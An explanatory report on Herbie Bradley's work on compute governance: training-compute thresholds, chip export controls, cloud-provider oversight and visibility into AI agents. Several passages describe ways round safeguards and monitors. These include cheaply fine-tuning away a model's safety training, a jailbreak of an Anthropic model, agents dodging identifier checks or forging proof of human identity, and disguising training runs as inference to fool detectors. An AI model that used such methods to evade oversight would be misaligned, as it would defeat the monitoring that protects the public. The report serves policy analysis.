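# Herbie Bradley on compute governance and hardware-based AI policy

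## What is compute governance, and what has Herbie Bradley written about it?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the computing power it depends on. Specialised chips supply this power, called compute, both when a company trains a model and when customers use it. Governments practise compute governance when they restrict who may buy the chips, require companies to report very large training runs, or impose safety duties only on models whose training exceeded a certain size. Herbie Bradley, an AI policy researcher who spent a little over a year on the British government's AI safety team, has written about parts of the subject, twice with academic co-authors and twice alone.

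Most of the laws measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This differs from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A leading AI chip of 2023 sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations per second in real training, so one chip would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, the figure that recurs in American law. A cluster of 25,000 such chips would need about four months.

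### Why regulators look to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute as a point of control. Its nineteen authors, who do not include Bradley, came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities. They compare the inputs needed to build an AI model (data, algorithms, compute and skilled people) and argue that compute is the one a government could actually control, because it has four properties.

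Compute is detectable because training a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) takes thousands of chips in one place, and they draw a great deal of electricity. The data centre behind GPT-4 probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts, and the report cites an estimate that only about 140 sites of that class existed in 2023. Underground data centres exist, but when the report was published, nobody had shown that one could house an AI supercomputer.

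Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Developers must own or rent chips, and an owner can disconnect the network cable as a last resort. Nobody can block access to an algorithm this way once it is published. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with talent, which is hard to measure and which civil liberties rightly protect from most controls.

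Finally, very few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Rivals cannot quickly enter any of these markets. The lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The authors concede that this concentration could fade.

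Sastry and colleagues consider trained models hard to detect and quantify. Running one copy takes a small fraction of the compute used in training, and copies can spread by download or theft. Some harms also spread beyond the place of use, as when a model designs a pathogen and the design circulates. For these reasons, they want rules on development as well as use, and they think a regulator could see development happening through the compute it requires.

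All this makes compute the easiest input to govern, but it doesn't mean governing compute is enough. The same report lists ways it could go wrong, including specialised models that are dangerous despite using little compute, better algorithms, smuggling and evasion, loss of privacy, and too much power for whoever controls the chips. The report recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, and its authors disagree considerably about which of its illustrative mechanisms to adopt.

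### The levers

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or rule applies to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 operations. A threshold identifies models that deserve scrutiny, but does not restrict the movement or sale of hardware. It is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and a regulator can check it afterwards. Crossing it costs millions, so the rule does not affect universities and small firms. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends it only as a filter that triggers closer examination, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models above the threshold may be harmless and some below it may be harmful.

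A reporting requirement is a duty to tell a government about large training runs, large computing clusters or test results. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large clusters had to disclose them even if they weren't training anything.

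An export control is a legal limit on selling or sending chips, chip-making equipment or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) abroad. Since November 2023, for example, US exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going, as Tolomia (2026) reports for Quartz.

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip that helps enforce a rule. For example, *AI in 2025*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, mentions a bill by Congressman Bill Foster that would require chips to verify their location, to prevent smuggling. In one common design, the chip answers a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger versions, such as chips that won't connect into large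 clusters or that need several parties' consent for a risky training run. They warn that some of these ideas still need fundamental research.

### The threshold laws, and what they count

A compute threshold needs a clear rule for counting compute, and there is no agreed standard. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, most estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They leave out test runs and fine-tuning, which is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour using a small fraction of the original compute.

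Biden's order set the first of these thresholds to take effect, which were 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order referred to the computing power used to train the model but did not specify whether later fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

The European threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer then has extra duties on evaluation, security and incident reporting, but may try to rebut the presumption. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* lists the Act among the emerging rules of this type. The count includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including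 pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the Act's timetable, these duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The US diffusion rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration in January 2025, mostly concerned chip exports, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose weights are not published) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, were exempt. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, if a company built a closed model on top of an open one, the control applied only if the company's additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For a finished model that had taken 4 × 10^26 operations, the company's share had to exceed 10^26. The rule also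 exempted any closed model trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

Sources differ on whether that rule was rescinded or is just not enforced, but in either case its controls on model weights have no practical effect. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, writes that Trump rescinded the framework. According to investingLive (2026), the administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In June 2026, Chris McGuire, a guest on the podcast ChinaTalk, still described the controls on model weights as unenforced.

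The same administration has since restricted models by other means. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export directive on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). McGuire described the directive as a private letter that covered foreigners' access to the model, including remote access and access by foreign nationals inside the United States. The government can use such a letter to restrict particular models from one company without needing a threshold.

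With no federal threshold in force, states have set their own. California's legislature first passed SB 1047, which would have treated a covered model as a new one once someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts most small companies that modify someone else's model.

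New York's RAISE Act began with a narrower test. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations whose training compute cost more than $100 million, plus cheaper models trained on the outputs of such a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes both acts as aimed at the biggest companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In a write-up of an interview with Sneha Revanur of the advocacy group Encode, Qureshi says that Illinois has gone further than California and passed third-party audits. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but it cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

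### Chip exports to China

The American controls date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) treats both restrictions as central to the competition between the countries. A year later the department tightened the limits, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that they didn't cover. The diffusion rule would have extended controls on compute to most of the world, and CNAS notes that it provoked a backlash from allies. The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them for the Commerce Department, announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider exports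 of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and that the bureau still presumes it will refuse shipments from third countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found the signals mixed, since members of Congress were looking for ways to stop Chinese firms from renting such chips remotely. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that sales to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, in Malaysia for instance, require licences. *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, describes this as closing a possible loophole that the department had created a year earlier, but a bureau spokesperson quoted by Tolomia said that the guidance only clarified requirements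 in place since 2023.

### Bradley's work

Bradley came to policy from machine learning. In 2022 and 2023 he was a researcher at EleutherAI, a collective that trains language models and publishes them openly, and at its offshoot CarperAI. At CarperAI he supervised volunteers building OpenELM, a tool that combines evolutionary algorithms with language models to produce varied synthetic data. He also co-authored *Pythia* (2023), which presents sixteen language models released with snapshots from throughout their training so that others could study how models learn. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School lists him as a doctoral student with interests in language models and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them.

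In summer 2023 he joined the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that autumn and is now the AI Security Institute. He stayed until October 2024. According to his homepage, his job was to build the team, advise on policy, research how to test frontier models and help organise the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the first government-level international meeting on AI safety. In his essay he claims only "a small hand" in the summit. Bektimirova later interviewed him in *The Codemakers* about Britain's prospects in AI and the institute's lessons for state capacity.

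Bradley calls himself an AI policy researcher in *About AI Pathways*, the introduction to the blog he started in January 2025. In a version of his homepage from after the summer of 2025, he says that he advises governments, think tanks and young companies, and that he is in the last year of his doctorate. He lists no new employer there.

Four of Bradley's texts relate to compute. The earliest, *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, December 2023), concerns the falling cost of modifying open-weight models. Bradley wrote it with Alan Chan, Ben Bucknall and David Krueger, and listed the AI Safety Institute as one of his two affiliations. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024), which has twelve authors including Bradley, discusses compute providers, the companies that supply and maintain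 the hardware, as possible partners in oversight. He wrote the other two alone for his blog, AI Pathways. *AI Strategy for a New American President* (January 2025) covers export controls on chips and model weights, and *Glimpses of AI Progress* (March 2025) covers shortages of compute and the falling cost of AI. His best-known later piece, *The Great Refactor* (August 2025), is about rewriting old software in safer programming languages and does not directly concern compute governance.

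## What could compute providers reveal about how AI models are used and modified?

Threshold laws apply to models based on the compute used to train them. Much of what people do with a model happens after that training, when they connect it to other software or train it further, often on rented chips. Bradley's two co-authored papers are about this later stage. Alan Chan is the first author of both, and Bradley does not appear to have led either, so the arguments are the groups' rather than Bradley's alone.

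### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues define an agent as an AI system with relatively high agency, meaning it acts directly in the world towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to reach them. A system that plans and books a holiday for its user would qualify. An image classifier has little agency. A language model on its own is not an agent, but it becomes more like one when someone adds scaffolding, software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory, planning steps and access to tools.

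The authors define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They think testing before release can't supply this information, because two copies of the same model can behave very differently once users give them different tools and instructions. An agent might also start other agents, and the authors knew of no method for detecting this. They assess three measures.

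An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a website. It could also point to an "agent card" that lists the agent's test results, its permissions and the person behind it. If a regulator received complaints about an agent running a financial scam, it could match the identifier on the transactions to the card and ask the company running the agent to shut it down.

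In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them, such as leaking sensitive data or starting to use a lot of compute. The company could then pause the agent until its user confirms the action, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. The monitoring doesn't require anyone to store a record.

Activity logs record an AI agent's actions so that investigators can later work out what went wrong and who was responsible. Some harms take a long time to show, so a company might need to keep the logs well after the agent has stopped running. Keeping them that long conflicts with promises companies make to business customers. Google's "no-logging" option, for instance, kept logs for only 72 hours.

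All of these measures depend on a deployer, the company that runs the agent and offers it to users as a service. A deployer can see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, so it can attach identifiers, monitor for problems and keep logs. In January 2024, these measures could cover the most capable models, which were available only through deployers. But a user who downloads an open-weight model and runs it alone has no deployer and can omit all of these measures. The paper adds that someone could assemble an agent from several companies' systems, none of which looks important enough by itself to justify the measures. A year later, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) still described visibility into agents as limited, even though developers can design agents to record their own actions automatically.

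### What a provider can see, and what it could ask for

The paper has one paragraph on how compute providers could help with agents that have no deployer. A very large deployment of agents could multiply one user's influence, and it uses enough compute for the owner of the chips to notice. Most businesses rent computing power because providers can supply it more cheaply at scale. A provider that can tell a customer is running agents on a large scale could ask for proof that the customer has adopted measures such as identifiers. The paper doesn't explain how the provider would tell, or what it should do if the customer refuses.

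*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) took up both questions two months later. Bradley is not an author of this paper, but Lennart Heim co-supervised the agents paper. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can probably tell whether a job is training a model or running one, and how much compute it has used, from billing records and basic data on hardware use that they already hold. A provider can't currently find out what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. The paper proposes that providers in some cases restrict access to compute for customers who break the rules.

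Later experiments support the claim about recognising training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using data on power, network traffic and chip activity. It also warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other work such as a climate simulation, and that nobody had published false-alarm rates. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), published five months later, partly fills that gap. It used 930 five-second traces from a current probe on one Nvidia H200 chip, recorded while the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. A hardened detector also caught at least 99% of the training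 under three of the four methods tested for disguising it as inference. These results came from a laboratory instrument on a single chip, though, whereas a data centre's electricity meter measures thousands of chips together.

These methods don't show whether a job is running an agent, because an agent running a scam and a chatbot helping with homework both count as inference. To find out, a provider would have to ask the customer or look inside the job.

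Oversight through compute providers would miss some users. Anyone who owns enough hardware doesn't need a provider. Small deployments don't stand out, and a customer can make a large one look small by splitting it between several providers, since coordination between them is the difficult part according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Customers can also move to countries with looser rules, which is why Heim and colleagues think the scheme depends on many governments adopting it. Big technology companies can run AI on their own machines, so *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, suggests having them keep the same records on themselves.

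### Tool providers, and an example

The agents paper gives a second answer, which also works for small deployments. Agents need outside services, such as payment systems and booking sites, to get much done, and the providers of those services could refuse any agent without an identifier. An agent can get round this by using the ordinary website as a person would. The service would then have to detect disguised agents or demand proof of human identity for risky actions, and an agent might forge or steal that proof. The paper still predicts that many users will accept identifiers, because the interfaces companies build for software are more convenient than web pages.

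Suppose a fraudster downloads an open-weight model, adds scaffolding that lets it search the web and send messages, and rents a server with eight chips. The provider knows the name on the account, the payment card, the hours rented and how heavily the chips are used. It could probably infer that the customer is running a model rather than training one, but it can't read the messages without opening the customer's data. An eight-chip rental is ordinary for a company that rents out tens of thousands of chips, so under the paper's proposal the provider wouldn't ask the customer any questions.

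If the fraudster then rents a thousand chips to run many copies, the provider notices and may ask for proof that the agents carry identifiers and keep logs. An honest company running a customer-service agent at this scale could comply, but the fraudster could supply false evidence or spread the work over several providers. The best remaining chance of stopping the scam is probably at the bank where the agent tries to open an account, if the bank checks identities well. Provider oversight therefore seems much better suited to tracking large, mostly legitimate deployments than to catching a determined criminal.

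The paper concedes that such monitoring would also have serious drawbacks. A provider that watches its customers' agents may learn sensitive things about the customers, and attackers could steal this data. Since a handful of companies dominate the market, monitoring their users would come close to monitoring much of society. Refusing service to unidentified agents could also push everyone towards a few approved deployers, who might keep excessive logs or serve some users badly.

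The paper suggests starting with voluntary standards, but acknowledges that these may not reveal malicious use. It proposes helping people who run their own agents get identifiers without going through a big company, and points to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. It also considers limiting the requirement to dangerous services, such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens, or reducing the legal liability of users who comply. It calls for more research on these measures and does not advocate adopting them immediately.

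### Provider oversight in 2026

American rules on compute providers have instead aimed to control foreign access to chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and, as the National Law Review summarised it, report foreigners they knew to be training large models. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in March 2025.

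Export rules have since added some of the same checks. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter seeking case-by-case review of a sale of H200-class chips to China must certify that the buyer will screen its remote customers. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

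A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held from 2009 until then that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, counted across linked data centres. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The new rule also formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model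 weights, so the diffusion rule's status is no longer in doubt.

These rules require companies to find out who is renting compute and how much. They do not require providers to look for agents, and they would not apply to the fraudster in the example if that person were based in Ohio or London.

### Cheap fine-tuning

A customer who rents chips can also use them to modify an existing model. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan and colleagues argue that fine-tuning was becoming cheap enough to change who could build a dangerous system. Someone who downloads a model's weights pays only to modify it, because the original developer has already paid for pre-training. Pre-training GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million.

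The December 2023 paper reviews techniques that were cutting the remaining cost. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers alongside them. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, it cut the numbers to train about 10,000-fold, with apparently no loss of performance. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. Combining the two cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold, so people could use fewer or cheaper chips. Groups can also share the cost by connecting their chips over a network. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers trained a model over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's, and training took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long.

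The paper's main example is a small group that wants to carry out a chemical attack. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change the group's motives, but it lowers the cost of getting a model that can coach its members through the work. The paper argues that it could also help states trying to stop such groups, but probably less. States struggle to trace attacks mainly because they lack sensors in the right places, which better models don't provide. On balance, the paper predicts more attempts. Cost-sharing also makes oversight harder, because scattered and perhaps anonymous developers could produce many capable models, and expert testing of each one is slow and expensive.

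The paper contains no experiments. It cites good evidence that people can strip out a model's safety training very cheaply, including a demonstration on Meta's Llama 2. The evidence that they can add a dangerous ability is much thinner. Doing so depends on finding suitable data, and some practical knowledge may not be written down anywhere. According to the paper, the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for chemical attacks, so its argument was about later ones. In August 2025, OpenAI researchers tried something close to adding a dangerous ability when they fine-tuned the open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result still fell short of o3, the company's closed model. This is somewhat reassuring about gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence about stronger models.

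Fine-tuning costs have kept falling. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model to reason at length, using 1,000 worked examples and 16 Nvidia H100 chips for 26 minutes. That is about seven chip-hours, which costs roughly $20 at ordinary rental prices.

### Why the threshold misses it

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10^18 operations, which a single leading chip of 2023 could perform in around three hours. The European threshold of 10^25 operations is more than two million times higher.

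California counts the developer's own fine-tuning towards the total, but this makes no practical difference when the addition is this small. Rules aimed at whoever modifies the model make no practical difference either. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, that person generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A threshold low enough to catch a three-hour job would also catch many students and small businesses.

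Compute providers can't fill this gap either. They might recognise the three hours as training, but they can't see the data that makes the job dangerous. Companies that offer fine-tuning of their own closed models are better placed, because customers send them the data and they can filter it.

The mitigations in Chan and colleagues' fine-tuning paper therefore apply before a model is released. Developers could try to make harmful fine-tuning as hard as training from scratch, an approach other researchers had shown in a proof of concept, or remove dangerous knowledge such as chemical synthesis. Chan and colleagues also call for safety training that survives later modification. They want to keep fine-tuning available for other uses, since independent researchers rely on it to study models and speakers of minority languages use it to adapt them. In response to the objection that training from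 scratch will become cheap anyway, they argue that this could take more than a decade, giving societies time to prepare.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start has shown some promise. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (Bradley was previously at both) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model then resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but it could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

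## What do Bradley's essays say about chips, export controls and reporting?

Bradley set out his views on chips and export controls in *AI Strategy for a New American President*, the first essay on his blog AI Pathways, published in January 2025, two months after Donald Trump won a second term. He wrote it for people who work on AI policy and researchers who want governments to use their results. Since the election he had talked to such people in Washington, San Francisco, New York, London and Brussels, and he thought almost everyone outside Washington was underestimating how much had changed.

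He begins with China, which he expected the new administration to treat as its main technological adversary. Most of his other predictions follow from this: more military use of AI, tighter security at the companies that build it, faster construction of data centres and power plants, and continued limits on chip sales. He then discusses the US AI Safety Institute (a small team in the Commerce Department that tested new models), international cooperation, the security of AI companies and the energy supply. He ends by suggesting a way to enforce export controls. Nearly all of this is forecasting, with only a handful of recommendations, so he does not necessarily support the policies he predicts. He does not discuss compute thresholds or hardware-enabled mechanisms.

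### Enforcing the limits on chips

Bradley thought the Trump administration would probably maintain and tighten export controls on chips to slow Chinese AI. He spent little time on whether the controls could do this. He worried that several agencies shared the work, and thought the results would depend on their coordination and efficiency.

To address that weakness, Bradley suggested sending some software engineers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles part of the enforcement of chip controls. DOGE was a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy were then preparing. Bradley had heard that it would place engineers inside government offices, where they could build tools and take problems straight to the White House. He thought they could plausibly make the bureau much more effective, but he did not say which of its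 tasks they should start with.

A post in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter, was more pessimistic about the bureau. According to the post, the bureau could conceivably build up its analytical skill as the Treasury's sanctions office had, but this would be much harder under an administration hostile to technical experts. A reply accepted the difficulty but argued that better enforcement was feasible, and that even with the bureau's existing capabilities, the controls had meaningfully limited how much compute Chinese organisations owned.

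Another problem with Bradley's suggestion was that DOGE's job included cutting staff, and an agency that investigates foreign buyers needs people. By November 2025 DOGE no longer existed as a central body. The bureau has since written complex rules on H200 sales and remote access without DOGE's help, but finding out who is using a data centre in Malaysia is harder than writing a rule.

A more technical remedy, the Chip Security Act, was moving through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The bill is meant to stop the illegal diversion of American chips, especially to China. If chips could confirm their own location, the bureau would need fewer investigators to find the missing ones, though it would still need people to act on the findings.

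### Did the controls tighten?

Bradley's forecast about the controls was roughly half right. In April 2025 the Commerce Department blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to comply with the Biden-era limits. Three months later the administration reversed the decision. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America was better off with China depending on American-designed chips than with China having none.

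In December 2025 Trump went further, announcing that he would approve licences for the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. According to Brookings, Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". The policy that followed in January 2026 caps total sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

The administration tightened the rules on Chinese use of chips outside China through its May 2026 guidance on overseas subsidiaries and its November 2026 rule on rented compute. A Chinese company can apply to buy H200s for use in China, but using them abroad has become harder. Bradley's forecast fits the overseas rules but not the reopening of direct sales, which matters more for a policy meant to slow Chinese AI.

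The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes three goals that a government might pursue when it regulates chip exports: control (keeping the technology from others), promotion (getting other countries to build on American technology) and leverage (trading chips for concessions, such as security standards). These goals help explain what Bradley missed when he assumed in his forecast that control would dominate. The administration also wanted promotion, and CNAS saw signs of this in the administration's large AI deals with Gulf states.

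Bradley foresaw part of this conflict. He expected a dispute between officials who wanted tight security and officials who wanted AI to spread through the economy, and he named David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two of Trump's technology advisers, as strong advocates of open-source AI. He thought the dispute would be over the security of models, but a similar disagreement also shaped chip policy.

### Are the controls worth having?

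Chatham House objects that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI. This objection to Bradley is weaker than it may seem, because he described the aim as slowing China down. A delay can be valuable if the country that gains time uses it well. But he doesn't estimate how long the delay might be, so readers can't judge from his essay whether it would justify the lost sales.

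Brookings makes a stronger case for loosening the controls. It argues that the critics' fears depend on superintelligence being close, and that AI progress seems to have levelled off. If so, strict controls might achieve little while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The claim about a plateau now looks wrong, since models improved quickly throughout 2026. The argument also doesn't address Bradley's main reason for expecting controls: the administration would see China as a technological rival and want to keep the American advantage in AI. That advantage could be worth keeping even if AI stayed far short of superintelligence.

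Export controls still cost American suppliers sales, but those who favour them reply that compute is worth more to the United States. CNAS (2025) argues that the country with the most compute can train the most advanced systems, run them at scale and carry out the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. It expected the American lead over China to widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered Chinese developers. Trump announced the H200 licences five months later, so this prediction was never properly tested. Former Trump officials still disagree with the change in policy. In June 2026, Feith (2026) defended export controls in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* as important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages.

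### Securing the models themselves

Chip controls are much less valuable if a rival can steal a trained model instead of training its own. Bradley therefore writes more about "securitization", by which he means better cyber and information security for frontier AI, especially for model weights. He takes a side here, calling the goal very valuable.

The main difficulty, which Bradley acknowledges, is that protecting American models achieves much less if Chinese companies and open-weight developers are close behind, since a rival has little reason to steal what it can nearly build or download. He already considered this an open question because of the progress of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. He also thought frontier capabilities would probably spread over time whatever governments did.

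He would secure the weights anyway because it gives the United States more options, which he describes as a personal intuition. He doesn't say which options. The best argument for his view is probably that a government can decide later to let a company publish protected weights, but nobody can recall weights that have leaked. The value of this option depends on how large the lead is when the government wants to use it.

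He expected the work to begin with partnerships, such as government security experts working inside AI companies. Selling the government a version of a model fine-tuned for defence would give both the company and the government another reason to protect the weights. He thought the Department of Energy would be a natural place to build high-security clusters with industry, because its national laboratories already run large computers, some of them classified.

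The objection Bradley took most seriously came from supporters of open-source AI, who want minimal security restrictions so that businesses can adopt the technology more easily. He thought their arguments were good and strongly believed the two positions could be reconciled, but left the explanation for a future piece.

Bradley also thought the government might put export controls on model weights, to keep some models from running outside American data centres. The Biden administration issued such controls the same month, but they had little practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's letter of June 2026 was a much more forceful intervention. Schneider (2026) recounts in *Emergency Pod* that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and took it offline by Friday. The apparent triggers were a jailbreak (a way of getting round the model's safeguards) and a phone call from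 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

This supports Bradley's broader expectation that the government would apply export law to models. But the letter controlled who could use the model, whereas he had written about where companies could run it. The restrictions were also short-lived. He had been more confident about tighter chip controls than about controls on models, but in June 2026 the government was stricter with models than with chips. A speaker quoted from Schneider's podcast complained that Canadians had lost access to the models while loopholes still let chips go to China.

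### Testing and reporting

Bradley expected Trump to repeal Biden's executive order, as Trump had promised. The order contained the federal reporting requirement for large training runs. Loesel (2026) notes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that when Trump revoked the order, he treated the duty to share test results as a threat to innovation and to the American lead over China.

Without a legal duty, a government has to rely on companies' willingness to share information. Bradley saw this arrangement first-hand when he helped organise the Bletchley summit. He thought the commitments companies made there and at the later summit in Seoul were useful as social pressure, because officials could cite them when asking for access to a model. But the commitments were not binding. They only made it politically harder to refuse, and he warned that a company might still do so when the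 stakes were high.

He was also sceptical that countries other than the United States could do much. Nearly all the leading developers were American, so other governments could influence them only through their wish to sell abroad. He thought the European Commission had greatly overhyped the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow European rules worldwide. He says nothing more direct about Europe's threshold law. He may have slightly overstated his case, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, although Meta refused.

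Bradley recommended that the US AI Safety Institute narrow its focus to national security. It had only a handful of technical experts, but he thought other parts of the government could use their skills. He saw hiring as the main obstacle, and reported that the institute had already lost at least one recruit from industry because of its strict conflict-of-interest policy. He thought it might do better inside the Department of Energy, which had a much larger budget and was running its own tests with AI companies.

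He was right that the institute would survive. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That is close to what he had recommended, although the institute stayed in the Commerce Department.

Bradley's prediction about testing in general was less accurate. He thought that testing models before release was ceasing to be the dominant way to govern frontier AI. In a list of what would be in and out of favour in policy, he put AI security and reliable AI for defence in favour. The items he listed as out of favour included external safety tests before release, risk assessment frameworks and mechanistic interpretability, which is close to one of his own research interests.

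This looked right for more than a year. Then in May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) complained that some officials now wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". In June Axios described voluntary testing, export controls and procurement guidelines as the building blocks of the administration's AI policy. Testing is only one part of that policy, so Bradley could still say that it no longer dominates, but it clearly matters again. He gave a reason to expect this in his own essay, where he argued that governments would take more interest in AI as it became more useful for military purposes. A government that sees a model as a possible weapon will probably want to test it before foreigners can use it.

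He also thought that a confusing patchwork of state laws would give the federal government a reason to override them, but doubted that Congress would make this a priority. Both predictions have held up so far. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a policy framework, to override state AI laws. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026), five of the framework's seven parts also call for new federal action. By June, Axios reported that Congress was stalled on AI, so the compute thresholds in California and New York survived.

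### Building more compute at home

Bradley's essay covers building compute as well as restricting it. He thought the American electricity grid was unprepared for the data centres companies were planning, and that without quick action a power shortage would limit economic growth. In one of his clearest recommendations, he suggested that the government could speed up permits, or fund and encourage new power plants and transmission lines.

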